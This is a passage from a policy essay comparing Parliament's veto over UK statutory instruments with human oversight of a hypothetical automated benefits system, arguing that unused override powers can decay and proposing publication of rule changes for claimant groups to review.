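Government vetoes cover far fewer decisions than the hypothetical benefits system would make. The committee that checks UK statutory instruments examined 1,324 in the whole 2024–26 session. The benefits system, running around the clock, would make that many decisions in about 48 minutes. Parliament's disuse of its veto is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could find one bad decision in a queue of 40,000.

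Opposition parties, journalists and affected businesses also read bills and rules looking for something to attack. An opposition politician can win votes by finding a mistake in a minister's rule. Nobody has a similar incentive to look for a woman whose wage record is wrong, and she may not know that other people have the same problem.

A political veto also influences the people drafting a proposal, who can foresee an objection and change the draft, whereas a system with fixed rules can't. A minister who revives an old power needs only valid legal authority and officials who obey, but an officer who tries to block a software decision after ten years without using the veto may find that the button no longer connects to the payment system, and no court ruling would fix that in time.

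The comparison is closest for the few large decisions that people make about an AI system, such as changing the rule it uses to match wage records. These changes affect many people at once. If the agency published each proposed change before it took effect, groups that represent claimants could read it and object.
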